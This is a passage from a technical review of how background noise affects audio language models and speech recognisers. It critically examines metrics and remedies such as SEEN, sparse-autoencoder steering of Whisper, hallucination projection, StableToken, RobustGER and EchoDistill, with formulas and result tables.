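As noise increased across the seven levels that Zhang and colleagues tested, SEE rose and clean-noisy agreement fell. The correlation between the two ranged from -0.96 to -1.00, depending on the model and task, and the paper's abstract gives its strength as 0.98.

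A correlation this strong is easy to get when both quantities change steadily with a third one. For example, the numbers from 1 to 7 correlate at 0.98 with their squares. Readings from a simple noise meter, with no access to the model, would probably correlate with agreement almost as well.

Holding the noise level fixed gives a harder test. The paper has the necessary figures for Qwen2.5-Omni at -10 dB, with one set of noise directions for all four kinds of noise. The SEE values are averages over speech, music and everyday sounds:

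| Noise | SEE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 2.21 | 74.8% |
| Crowd | 2.85 | 69.7% |
| Machinery | 2.99 | 73.5% |
| Traffic | 3.21 | 67.9% |

White noise and traffic fit the expected order, but machinery has a higher SEE than crowd noise and does less harm. Four noise types are too few to show whether SEE predicts harm. It would be more useful to know whether, at the same noise level, SEE predicts which individual recordings change the model's answer.

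SEE doesn't always rise with the noise, either. In tests of speech with white noise, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 1.84 on clean audio, 2.01 at 10 dB, 1.80 at 0 dB and 1.77 at -10 dB, the noisiest level. Scores from different models also aren't comparable. Step-Audio 2 mini scored at least 5.4 on clean audio, while Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 3.7 even at -10 dB. SEE is therefore a poor tool for choosing the more robust model, one of the uses Zhang and colleagues suggest.

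### Denoised audio inside the model

In Zhang and colleagues' table, denoising lowered SEE in 39 of 48 cases across four denoisers, three models and four tasks. Seven of the nine increases came from one denoiser, SEGAN. These results conflict with the paper's claim that denoised recordings generally have a higher SEE than the noisy originals.

For Qwen2.5-Omni on speech questions, a wavelet denoiser lowered SEE from 1.63 to 0.40, below the clean value of 0.66, but agreement still dropped from 77.7% to 68.0%. This is probably because a denoiser does much of its harm by deleting speech, and missing speech adds nothing along the noise directions.

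A simpler measurement in the same paper supports the claim that denoising harms the model's internal representation of the sound. Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the activations for clean and noisy recordings, then between those for clean and denoised recordings. At -10 dB, nearly every denoiser moved the activations further from the clean ones. For speech in MiniCPM-o, wavelet denoising lowered the similarity from 0.53 to 0.34.

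### SEEN, the matching remedy

Signal Embedding Energy Neutralization (SEEN) subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the noise directions:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{A}}_{\ell} = \mathbf{A}_{\ell} - \lambda \, \mathbf{A}_{\ell} \mathbf{Q}_{\ell} \mathbf{Q}_{\ell}^{\top}$$

With the default strength $\lambda = 1$, it removes that part entirely. The method needs no training and adds almost no computing time, but someone has to record the noise where the model will run.

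In the two-dimensional example, SEEN turns (4, 3) into (4, 0). If the same request without noise would have given (5, 0), the noise has also weakened the speech component from 5 to 4, and the subtraction can't restore it.

Zhang and colleagues report an advantage of 6.7 points over existing denoisers. They call this accuracy in one place, but the figure is agreement. It matches their results for Qwen2.5-Omni at -10 dB, averaged over the four kinds of noise:

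| Treatment | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Four denoisers, average | 65.2% |
| None | 71.4% |
| SEEN | 72.0% |

Doing nothing already beats the denoisers by 6.2 points. SEEN adds about half a point to that.

The results with white noise are similar. On music questions, SEEN raised agreement by 0.3 points for Step-Audio 2 mini, 0.7 for MiniCPM-o and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Across all three subjects, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 1.3 points, or one to four more matching answers out of 300. All nine combinations of model and subject improved, so SEEN may well have a small real effect. But it also changed between 0.3% and 3.7% of the answers on clean audio, and agreement doesn't measure whether those changes were for better or worse.

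SEEN also provides the best test of whether the energy that SEE measures causes the changed answers. Subtracting everything along the noise directions forces SEE to almost zero, far below its value on clean audio. If that energy were the cause, agreement should then have recovered. With white noise, the models had lost about 23 points of agreement on average, and SEEN restored 0.7. The energy seems to be mostly a sign of noise and only a minor cause of the errors.

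Zhang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in an appendix, where they write that strong noise destroys information that subtraction cannot restore. Their cosine measurements fit this. At -10 dB, SEEN moved the activations slightly closer to the clean ones in three of nine cases and slightly further from them in the other six. It did better under milder noise, raising the cosine from 0.58 to 0.66 for speech in MiniCPM-o at -5 dB.

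### Where in the encoder noise shows up

Several studies find that noise is easiest to identify in the later layers. When Zhang and colleagues restricted SEE to the first third of the layers, few noise directions passed the selection, and the scores were close to zero even for noisy audio.

Aparin and colleagues tested whether activations in Whisper's encoder can predict hallucinations. They gave the model recordings without speech and trained a simple classifier on each encoder layer's activations to predict which recordings would lead to text. In Whisper-large-v3, the classifiers ranked a random hallucinating recording above a random non-hallucinating one 77% of the time, averaged over all layers. Classifiers trained on the last layers did best. The encoder's representation of the sound therefore affects how likely the model is to invent text before the decoder writes a word.

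*Beyond Transcription* (2025) tests what happens when the decoder receives activations from a lower encoder layer, skipping the layers above it. With layer 26 of Whisper's encoder, one recording came out as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom," which nobody had said. Repetition loops began at layer 27 and affected about 60% of the 400 recordings at the worst point. Qwen2-Audio wrote "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of its 400 recordings, possibly because an emotion dataset contains that sentence. The experiment shows that activations a decoder can't interpret are enough to produce fluent false text and loops, but it doesn't model noise, because the decoders had never received such input in training.

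A model can also learn to separate noise from speech. *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR* (2025) describes a recogniser that splits its encoding into speech tokens and a remainder. A classifier given only the remainder correctly identified the type of background noise 98.2% of the time when that type had been in the training data.

The damage may happen before the late layers. If noise covers a consonant in the spectrogram, the consonant is missing from every layer that follows. The late layers are still a convenient place to detect noise, and perhaps to make the model stop generating text.

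### Steering Whisper with a sparse autoencoder

Correcting the model's output by changing its activations is much easier when a recording contains no speech, because there are no words to recover and the model only has to output no text.

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. Aparin and colleagues first tried the simplest version. They averaged the activations for non-speech recordings on which Whisper produced no text, subtracted the average for recordings on which it hallucinated, and added twice the difference at the last encoder layer. This lowered Whisper-large-v3's hallucination rate only slightly, from 86.9% to 82.4%.

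A single number in an activation vector usually reflects several properties of the sound at once, so changing it has side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector $\mathbf{h}$ as a much longer list of features $\mathbf{z}$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{strongest}(E\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}) \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{rebuilt}} = F\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}$$

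Training determines the matrices $E$ and $F$ and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The function "strongest" keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. For Whisper-large-v3, the 1,280 numbers become 10,240 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds, and found features that respond to laughter, sighs or particular speech sounds.

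To steer Whisper, Aparin and colleagues trained another classifier to predict hallucinations from these features and picked the ten with the largest weights. They then shifted each one away from hallucination:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha \, \mathbf{s} \odot \bar{\mathbf{z}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{s}$ contains -1 for features that make hallucination more likely, +1 for those that make it less likely, and 0 for the rest. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature, and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ contains each feature's average value. With $\alpha = 5$, a harmful feature that averages 0.2 goes down by 1. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the altered feature values.

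| Whisper-large-v3 | Hallucination rate, no speech | WER, harder audiobooks | Character errors, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.9% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Simple steering, layer 32 | 82.4% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Ten features, layer 32 | 29.0% | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Ten features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 7.6% | 59.9% |

Steering at two layers gives the lowest hallucination rate, 27.3%, but almost doubles the errors on harder English audiobooks. Steering at layer 32 alone gives nearly the same rate and adds far fewer errors, so it looks like the better choice for English.

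Neither setting is usable for Chinese. Aparin and colleagues point out that the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech. Even without steering, passing the activations through it raised the Chinese error rate from 9.3% to 19.1%, averaged over the layers.

The strength of the steering also matters. In *AudioSAE*, moderate steering of Whisper-small reduced the share of non-speech recordings that the model rated as speech from 37% to 11%, while the WER on clean audiobooks rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. At three times that strength, the false detections almost disappeared, but the WER reached 98.4%.

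### Hallucination space projection

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala intervene in Whisper's decoder instead. They ran Whisper on 1,200 clips of everyday sounds and separated the clips that led to text from those that didn't. They then paired clips from the two groups, subtracted one decoder activation from the other, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these differences. For Whisper-large-v3 they kept four directions, at decoder layer 28, as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{B}$. The correction has the same form as SEEN:

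$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha \, (\mathbf{h} \mathbf{B}^{\top}) \, \mathbf{B}$$

Unlike SEEN's directions, which come from noise itself, these come from the difference between noise that triggers text and noise that doesn't.

The subtraction works by raising Whisper's estimate that a recording contains no speech. Whisper's software then discards the text if the estimate exceeds 0.6. To protect real speech, a gated version first transcribes each recording normally, then transcribes it again with the subtraction only if the estimate is at least 0.05.

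| Whisper-large-v3 | Unchanged | Gated | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, everyday sounds (ESC-50) | 44.3% | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| Hallucinations, mixed sounds (FSD50K) | 21.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| WER, clean audiobooks | 4.1% | 6.2% | 13.0% |
| Clean audiobook clips rejected as non-speech | 0.04% | 2.9% | 10.5% |

Most of the extra word errors seem to come from rejected clips, in which every word counts as deleted. If the rejected clips were of average length, losing 2.9% of clips would add almost 3 points to the WER, and the measured increase is 2.1. The remaining clips are probably transcribed about as accurately as before. A missing passage can still be worse than a misspelt one, and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging rejected clips for review instead of deleting them.

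The gate protects speech less well in Whisper-medium, where it rejected 4.1% of the clean audiobook clips and 10.0% of the harder ones.

### Why the starting rates differ so much

All these studies test Whisper-large-v3 on the city sounds of UrbanSound8K, but they report different hallucination rates for the unmodified model. *Calm-Whisper*, also in the table, first tested switching off three of the decoder's 20 attention heads (the parts of a layer that combine information from different positions in the text) and then used extra training.

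| Method | Hallucination rate | WER, clean audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads switched off | 99.97% → 24.1% | 2.1% → 3.6% |
| Ten features, layer 32 | 96.0% → 30.7% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
| Ten features, layers 26 and 32 | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% |
| Projection, gated | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.1% → 6.2% |
| Projection, always on | 76.1% → 0.9% | 4.1% → 13.0% |

The main reason is probably again the rule for discarding text. *Calm-Whisper* counts any output as a hallucination, which gives a rate of almost 100%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala ignore text if the no-speech estimate is above 0.6. Aparin and colleagues use the same threshold but discard text only if its average log-probability is also -1 or lower. A value of -1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%, so any text that Whisper generates with more confidence counts as a hallucination, however high the no-speech estimate.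 Short stock phrases can easily exceed this level of confidence. In *Calm-Whisper*, the output for 55% of the clips was the single word "so".

The rate also depends heavily on the threshold. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that the unchanged model's rate on FSD50K rose from 21% at a threshold of 0.6 to 40% at 0.7 and 68% at 0.9.

The rate of 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found isn't comparable either, because it leaves out bare punctuation and comes mostly from another collection.

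The final rates in the table therefore don't show which method works best. The 2.7% for gated projection would presumably be higher under Aparin and colleagues' rule, which counts a confident transcript even if the no-speech estimate is high. *Calm-Whisper* chose its three heads using the same clips it reports results on, so its 24.1% may be somewhat optimistic. The unchanged model's WER also ranges from 2.1% to 4.1% across studies on the same audiobooks, so only the change within each study is informative.

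Both steering and projection are also scored after Whisper's filter has removed some of the text. Both methods may help much less when Whisper runs without this filter, and Zolkepli describes that setup as normal in production.

### The cost on noisy speech

All the speech in these tests was read aloud, mostly from audiobooks, and none of the studies added noise to it. They therefore didn't test the most important case here, a person speaking in a noisy place. Noise probably raises Whisper's no-speech estimate for such recordings, so the gate would open more often and the correction could push real speech over the deletion threshold.

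The tests also don't include stock phrases that someone really says, which the quiet Malay version of Whisper often missed. Across the five versions that Zolkepli compared, the rate of writing words over non-speech sounds correlated with the rate of recovering spoken phrases at 0.63. Five models provide only weak evidence, but steering and projection could easily make a model miss spoken phrases too.

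For recordings with clear speech and long gaps, voice activity detection still seems the safer choice. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's comparison, the average hallucination rate on non-speech audio was 5.2% with voice activity detection and 4.1% with gated projection. But voice activity detection rejected none of the audiobook clips, and the word error rate on the clean ones was 2.7%, compared with 6.2% for gated projection.

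## Can models be trained to keep the meaning?

Subtracting noise inside an already trained model restored almost none of the answers that noise had changed. Training can do more, because it changes how the model uses the evidence left in a noisy recording. Researchers have trained whole models on noisy recordings, and they have also trained the step that turns sound into tokens and a second model that corrects the transcript. The newest approach trains a model to respond to a noisy recording as it would to the clean one. In its main test, this approach recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to heavy noise.

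### Noisy recordings with correct answers

The simplest method is to mix noise into recordings with known transcripts or answers, then train the model to give the same outputs. *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this on a large scale for an Alibaba speech recogniser built around a language model. The team mixed 110,000 hours of fairly clean speech with noise, at an average SNR of 10 dB. On real recordings from eleven kinds of places, the average WER fell from 13.32% to 11.58%.

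Most of that gain came from a few settings, such as supermarkets, where WER fell from 14.27% to 8.81%, and dinners, where it fell from 14.02% to 9.88%. In canteens, it fell only from 20.67% to 20.34%.

The team also tried to stop the model from inventing text. They inserted silence into recordings before adding noise, so that some stretches contained only noise, with no words in the transcript. A later stage of training penalised invented text in proportion to its length. That stage included recordings in which people really do repeat themselves, so that the model wouldn't learn to delete every repetition. It lowered the average WER slightly, to 11.45%. *Whisper-Aware LLM* found that FunASR, apparently a related system, often wrote text for noise-only files, so invented text may still be a problem.

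Noisy training is less reliable on a small scale. Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under Noise*, trained four sizes of Whisper on about 60 hours each of Sundanese and Javanese, either clean or with added noise. They tested the models with kinds of noise that weren't in the training data. These are the results for Whisper-large-v3:

| Language and training | WER, clean speech | WER, low SNR |
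|---|---|---|
| Sundanese, clean | 3.7% | 79.9% |
| Sundanese, noisy | 4.1% | 41.4% |
| Javanese, clean | 21.1% | 100.8% |
| Javanese, noisy | 22.5% | 115.0% |

Training with noise helped at low SNR in six of the eight combinations of model size and language. It worsened results on clean speech in all eight, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. Error rates went above 100%, so a few repetition loops could have decided some of these comparisons.

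The kind of noise used in training also matters. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) compared training noises on 50 hours of English-to-Hindi speech. Recorded and simulated everyday noise worked about equally well, and both beat pink noise (a hiss that is stronger at low frequencies), which beat white noise. The noisy tests also used recorded and simulated everyday noise, so these two may have worked better partly because they resembled the test noise.

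Yin and colleagues object that no training set can cover every noise a model will encounter, that retraining is expensive, and that it can make a model worse at what it already does well. The losses on clean Sundanese and Javanese speech support the last point.

### Keeping the tokens the same

Some audio language models receive sound as a sequence of tokens, much like text. A speech tokeniser produces the tokens by replacing each continuous sound vector with the number of an entry in a fixed list. If noise pushes a vector just across the boundary between two entries, the token changes completely. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the sequence changes by counting the edits needed to turn the noisy sequence into the clean one, expressed as a percentage. The average across six kinds of noise and distortion was 26.2% for the most stable existing tokeniser of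 the same type.

Their own tokeniser, StableToken, computes each token five times in parallel and takes a vote. Each of the five branches produces 13 bits, and the majority decides each bit separately:

$$b_j = \text{sign}\left( \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} b_{ij} \right)$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is bit $j$ from branch $i$, written as +1 or -1. In one published example with five branches, the correct token is number 3485. Noise flipped the same bit in two branches, which gave 3517, and a different bit in a third, which gave 3357. The other two were right, so a vote between whole tokens would have tied 3485 with 3517. But at least three branches were right on each bit, so voting bit by bit gave 3485.

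During training, one or two of the branches receive a noisy version of the recording and the others receive the clean one. An extra loss penalises each branch for its distance from the average of all five:

$$L_{\text{consensus}} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \bar{\mathbf{p}} \rVert^2$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the output of branch $i$ before rounding to bits, and $\bar{\mathbf{p}}$ is the average across branches. Since most branches have clean input, the average stays close to the clean value, and training pulls the noisy branches towards it.

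StableToken reduced the change in the sequence from 26.2% to 10.2%. On unfamiliar real noise, the sequence changed by 24.5% in a version with one branch and no noisy training. Using five branches reduced this to 21.5%, then adding noisy training reduced it to 17.4%, and adding the consensus loss reduced it to 11.0%. The consensus loss therefore contributed about half of the improvement.

Stable tokens are useful only if they still preserve the words, so Song and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on them. With unfamiliar real noise at 0 dB, its word error rate (WER) was 20.3%, compared with 29.9% with the baseline tokeniser.

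On CHiME-4, which includes real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, WER was 35.9% with StableToken and 51.1% with the next best tokeniser. But in *Large Language Models Are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured only 12.6% for Whisper-large-v2 on the real CHiME-4 test recordings. The scoring may differ between the papers, but the gap is large. StableToken seems to reduce a weakness of discrete tokens without making this model as accurate as an ordinary speech recogniser.

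### Correcting the transcript afterwards

A different approach leaves the recogniser alone and trains a language model to correct its output. In the system that Hu and colleagues built, RobustGER, Whisper produces five candidate transcripts and a language model learns to write the correct one from them. Candidates tend to differ more when there is more noise. RobustGER uses this by turning each candidate $Y_i$ into a sentence vector $\mathbf{v}(Y_i)$ and subtracting the vectors in pairs:

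$$\mathbf{e}_{ij} = \mathbf{v}(Y_i) - \mathbf{v}(Y_j)$$

Five candidates give ten such differences. The system does the same for individual words and feeds all the differences to the language model as a description of the noise. The last column of the table shows the lowest WER possible using only words that appear in the candidates:

| Recordings | Whisper | Correction only | RobustGER | Lowest possible |
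|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiME-4 | 12.8% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| VoiceBank-DEMAND | 13.0% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 5.9% |
| NOIZEUS | 14.5% | 13.8% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Audiobooks with added noise | 12.7% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| RATS | 45.7% | 45.2% | 43.2% | 23.6% |

RobustGER halved the errors only on CHiME-4. On the other collections, WER fell by 1 to 2.5 points. Most of the CHiME-4 gain came from correction without the noise description. The CHiME-4 speakers read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, so the language model may have benefited from learning the newspaper's vocabulary and style.

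Later results for RobustGER were also more modest. In *Denoising GER*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that RobustGER lowered WER from a better baseline of 7.8% to 6.3% on the real CHiME-4 test recordings. Their own system, which also gives the language model the audio, reached 5.3%.

In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the speaker said that some companies "will also have to take write offs". All five candidates had either "write ups", which reverses the meaning, or "ride outs", which makes no sense here. RobustGER corrected this to "write offs", although no candidate contained that phrase. The language model must have relied largely on what companies usually have to take, and this kind of guess can also replace a correct word with a more common one.

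Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash introduces errors into correct transcripts, without training it for the task. When it corrected its own transcripts without the recording, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the fully correct ones, depending on the collection. With the recording, it did so in 1% to 3%. In one medical dictation, without the recording, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". In another, Whisper had misspelt the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", and Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. With the recording, it got both right.

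The overall WER on the medical recordings hardly reflected this damage. Correction without the recording also joined split words such as "post operative", which the scoring rewarded. The instructions changed along with the audio, which weakens the comparison, and Voxtral, a model that rarely edits, didn't show the same pattern. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to let a language model correct transcripts of noisy speech without access to the recording.

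### EchoDistill: learning from clean audio

When a model trains on correct answers, the text before each new token is always correct. In use, the model continues from its own text, which may already contain a mistake. Luo and colleagues' proposed method, EchoDistill, therefore trains the model on answers it generates from noisy audio.

The method uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. Training updates only the student, which receives the noisy recording and generates several answers to a question. The teacher receives the clean recording. Both copies then calculate the probability of every possible token at each position in the student's answers. The question and the preceding text are the same for both, so at the start of training any difference between their probabilities comes from the noise.

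The distillation loss measures this difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$D = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} q_t(v) \ln \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, $q_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability and $p_t(v)$ the student's. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly.

Take the recording in which the speaker says there will never be peace, and suppose the answer so far is "The speaker thinks there will". With invented probabilities, and all other words treated as one, the calculation for the next word is:

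| Next word | Teacher (clean) | Student (noisy) | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 80% | 30% | 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.30) = 0.785 |
| always | 15% | 60% | 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.60) = -0.208 |
| any other | 5% | 10% | 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) = -0.035 |
| **Total** | | | **0.542** |

A model computes a raw score for each word, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the divergence with respect to a word's score is $p - q$. Training therefore raises the score for "never" in proportion to 0.50, and lowers the scores for "always" and the other words in proportion to 0.45 and 0.05. If one step changed the scores by these amounts, the student's probability for "never" would rise from 30% to 51%, and the divergence would fall to 0.18. Real steps are much smaller, and each one has to work for many tokens at once.

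### Rewards for correct answers

The teacher can be wrong even with clean audio, so EchoDistill also rewards correct answers. To the ordinary reward $r$ it adds a bonus for agreeing with the teacher:

$$r' = r + \beta \, b \, e^{-D}$$

The gate $b$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer gets no bonus. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, and the software keeps the total between -1 and 2. The factor $e^{-D}$ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0.58 for a divergence $D$ of 0.54.

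The method then compares the answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 before the bonus, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If two of four answers are correct, with agreement factors of 0.90 and 0.58, the rewards are 1.45, 1.29, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.11, 0.88, -1.00 and -1.00. Without the bonus, both correct answers would have an advantage of 1, and if all four answers were correct, every advantage would be zero and this part of training would have no effect.

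The last step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits. It uses the ratio

$$w = \exp(\ell_{\text{student}} - \ell_{\text{teacher}})$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability that each copy gives to the answer's tokens. For $K$ answers, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\left( w_k A_k,\; \text{clip}(w_k, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_k \right)$$

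The clip function keeps $w$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Training stops making a correct answer more likely once $w$ passes the upper limit, and stops making a wrong answer less likely once $w$ falls below the lower limit. In the standard method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the ratio compares the student with a slightly earlier version of itself to keep each update small. Luo and colleagues compare the student with the teacher instead.

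With this choice, if the teacher assigns a low probability to a correct answer, $w$ may already be above the upper limit, and this loss then does not push the student towards that answer. The complete training loss is a weighted sum of the policy loss and the distillation loss. The distillation loss has no gate, so it pulls the student towards the teacher even where the teacher is wrong.

### Results at -10 dB

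Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 14,397 pairs of clean and noisy recordings, with ten kinds of noise at levels from -10 to 30 dB. They tested it on 3,600 questions from another collection at -10 dB:

| Training | Correct answers, noisy audio | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | |
| Ordinary training, first version | 60.3% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary training, second version | 60.0% | 3.9% |
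| EchoDistill | 62.9% | 21.0% |

Both ordinary versions used noisy recordings with correct answers. EchoDistill corrected 297 wrong answers and changed 167 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 2.4 to 4.8). Accuracy on clean audio didn't fall. Two other models gained less than one point on noisy audio.

Luo and colleagues also trained versions without some of the parts:

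| Version | Correct answers, noisy audio |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no teacher | 59.9% |
| Distillation only | 61.2% |
| Standard GRPO with a penalty for differing from the teacher | 61.5% |
| EchoDistill with the standard GRPO ratio | 61.0% |
| EchoDistill without the gate | 61.0% |
| Full EchoDistill | 62.9% |

The teacher clearly matters, since distillation alone achieved about half of the total gain. The evidence for the other parts is weaker. EchoDistill does almost 2 points better than distillation alone when it has both the gate and the new ratio, but slightly worse if either is removed. The parts may only work in combination, but each version comes from a single training run, and another run could easily change their ranking.

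Another test adds to this doubt. Luo and colleagues mixed new noise into each of 600 recordings twice and compared EchoDistill with the version of GRPO that also uses the teacher. EchoDistill was ahead by 1.2 points, but the interval runs from -1.3 to 3.7, which includes zero. The published intervals account for the choice of questions and noise but not for variation between training runs.

Copying a teacher that makes mistakes seems to have done little harm. On questions the teacher got wrong, the student gave the teacher's wrong answer 34.2% of the time after EchoDistill, compared with 33.9% before training. It gave the right answer 42.1% of the time, up from 39.8%, though GRPO with the teacher penalty did slightly better, at 43.3%. But the published percentages imply the teacher was right on only about 60% of all the questions in this check, while the same model answered 76.6% correctly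 with clean audio. The teacher's answers must have been judged in some other way here, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this result.

### Milder noise, new noises and damaged recordings

The benefit of EchoDistill shrinks quickly as the noise gets weaker. On a smaller set of 1,200 questions, the changes in accuracy compared with the untrained model were:

| SNR | Change, in points |
|---|---|
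| -10 dB | +6.00 |
| -5 dB | +2.08 |
| 0 dB | +1.17 |
| 5 dB | +0.08 |
| 10 dB | -1.25 |

The gain at -10 dB is larger here than on the full 3,600 questions, so 3.6 points is the better estimate for that level. The training data included mild noise, so a lack of it can't explain the pattern. A model loses less to mild noise, so there is less to recover. The loss at 10 dB is only 15 questions.

The gain is also smaller with noises that weren't in the training data. Luo and colleagues tested six of these, including rain, typing and a ticking clock. At -10 dB, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.8%, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance on one of their two tests. Averaged over -10, -5 and 0 dB, the gain was 0.8 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero.

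EchoDistill gained 1.9, 2.3 and 4.5 points on three other sets of questions at -10 dB. Only the largest gain, on questions about spoken dialogues, was clearly above zero.

EchoDistill didn't help with damage to the signal itself. Across 15 conditions with echo, clipping, compression, filtering or missing frequencies, accuracy changed by -0.5 points on average, with an interval from -2.2 to 1.3. But this test had little chance of showing a benefit, because the damage had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by only about one point, from 76.3% to 75.4%. A test with more severe damage would be more informative.

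### Does the trained model use the recording more?

The gain at -10 dB could mean that the trained model gets more information from noisy recordings, or that it has become better at choosing an answer without them. Luo and colleagues repeated their replacement test after training, with the same 1,200 questions as before:

| Audio | Correct answers after training | Gain from training, in points |
|---|---|---|
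| Matching noisy recording | 63.3% | 6.0 |
| Silence | 59.3% | 4.3 |
| Another question's recording | 60.3% | 6.3 |
| Unrelated recording | 56.9% | 4.9 |

The trained model uses the recording. It scores 4.0 points higher with the matching recording than with silence, 3.1 points higher than with another question's recording, and 6.4 points higher than with an unrelated recording. The intervals for these differences all exclude zero.

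But most of the improvement also appeared without the right recording. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points with silence, so better use of the sound can account for only about 1.7 of the 6.0 points gained with the right recording. Even that 1.7 could be chance, because before training, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the right recording than with silence, and that difference had a margin of error of almost 3 points. The right recording's lead over another question's recording shrank slightly after training.

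It isn't clear what else the model learned. It may have benefited from practice with multiple-choice questions, but ordinary training on noisy recordings should have provided that practice too, and that training added only about a point on the larger test. The model may also have become better at relying on the text when the sound is useless. Luo and colleagues reordered the options of 120 questions to check whether it had learned to favour certain answer positions, but the results were inconclusive.

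The hand-picked examples show that the trained model uses the sound at least some of the time. Given the noisy recording about peace, it correctly answered that the speaker believes peace will never be achieved, but given an unrelated recording, it answered that peace will be achieved.

In two further tests, the trained model did not clearly outperform the untrained one. In the first, the team added noise only to the part of each recording that mattered most for the answer. The trained model got 68.1% of 470 questions right, and the untrained model got 68.3%. In the second, the models answered 300 open questions at -10 dB. An automatic judge marked 38% of the trained model's answers correct, compared with 36% before training, a difference well within the margin of error. The trained model scored 13.7 points higher with the matching recording than with silence, so it did depend on the sound.

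## What does robustness cost in accuracy?

Luo and colleagues trained three models with EchoDistill, and the gain of 3.6 points on noisy questions came from one of them. For another, Step-Audio 2 mini, the training made answers to clean and noisy recordings match much more often but barely increased the number of correct answers. Other remedies reduce accuracy on clean audio, miss background sounds that matter, delete real speech or take much longer to run.

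### Stable answers and correct answers

Luo and colleagues compared five remedies at -10 dB, using 1,200 questions each about music, everyday sounds and speech. One denoiser uses wavelets, one filters the spectrogram (STFT) and one is a neural network (DFL). The other two remedies are SEEN, which subtracts noise inside the model, and EchoDistill. For each remedy, the table gives the change from the untreated model in accuracy on noisy audio, then the change in clean-noisy agreement. Both are in percentage points, averaged over the three subjects.

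| Remedy | Step-Audio 2 mini | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelets | -3.0 / -3.6 | -2.9 / -3.3 | -2.4 / -1.2 |
| STFT | +0.2 / -0.3 | +0.2 / +1.2 | -0.6 / +0.8 |
| DFL | -1.2 / -1.0 | -1.1 / 0.0 | -0.4 / +1.6 |
| SEEN | -3.3 / +2.2 | 0.0 / +0.3 | +0.1 / -0.4 |
| EchoDistill | +0.2 / +7.6 | +3.6 / +4.8 | +0.9 / +2.2 |

In five of the 15 cases, accuracy and agreement moved in opposite directions. The clearest example is SEEN on everyday sounds with Step-Audio 2 mini. Agreement rose 6.7 points, from 70.4% to 77.2%, while accuracy fell 3.7 points, or 44 fewer correct answers out of 1,200. EchoDistill's average accuracy gain of 0.2 points on the same model is only about eight more correct answers out of 3,600.

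Some simple bookkeeping explains how this can happen. Let *R* be the share of questions a model gets right on both recordings, *W* the share where it gives the same wrong answer to both, and *L* the share it gets right only on the noisy one. Agreement is *R* + *W*, and noisy-input accuracy is *R* + *L*. If all answers are readable, then:

$$\text{GSR} - \text{Acc}_{\text{noisy}} = W - L$$

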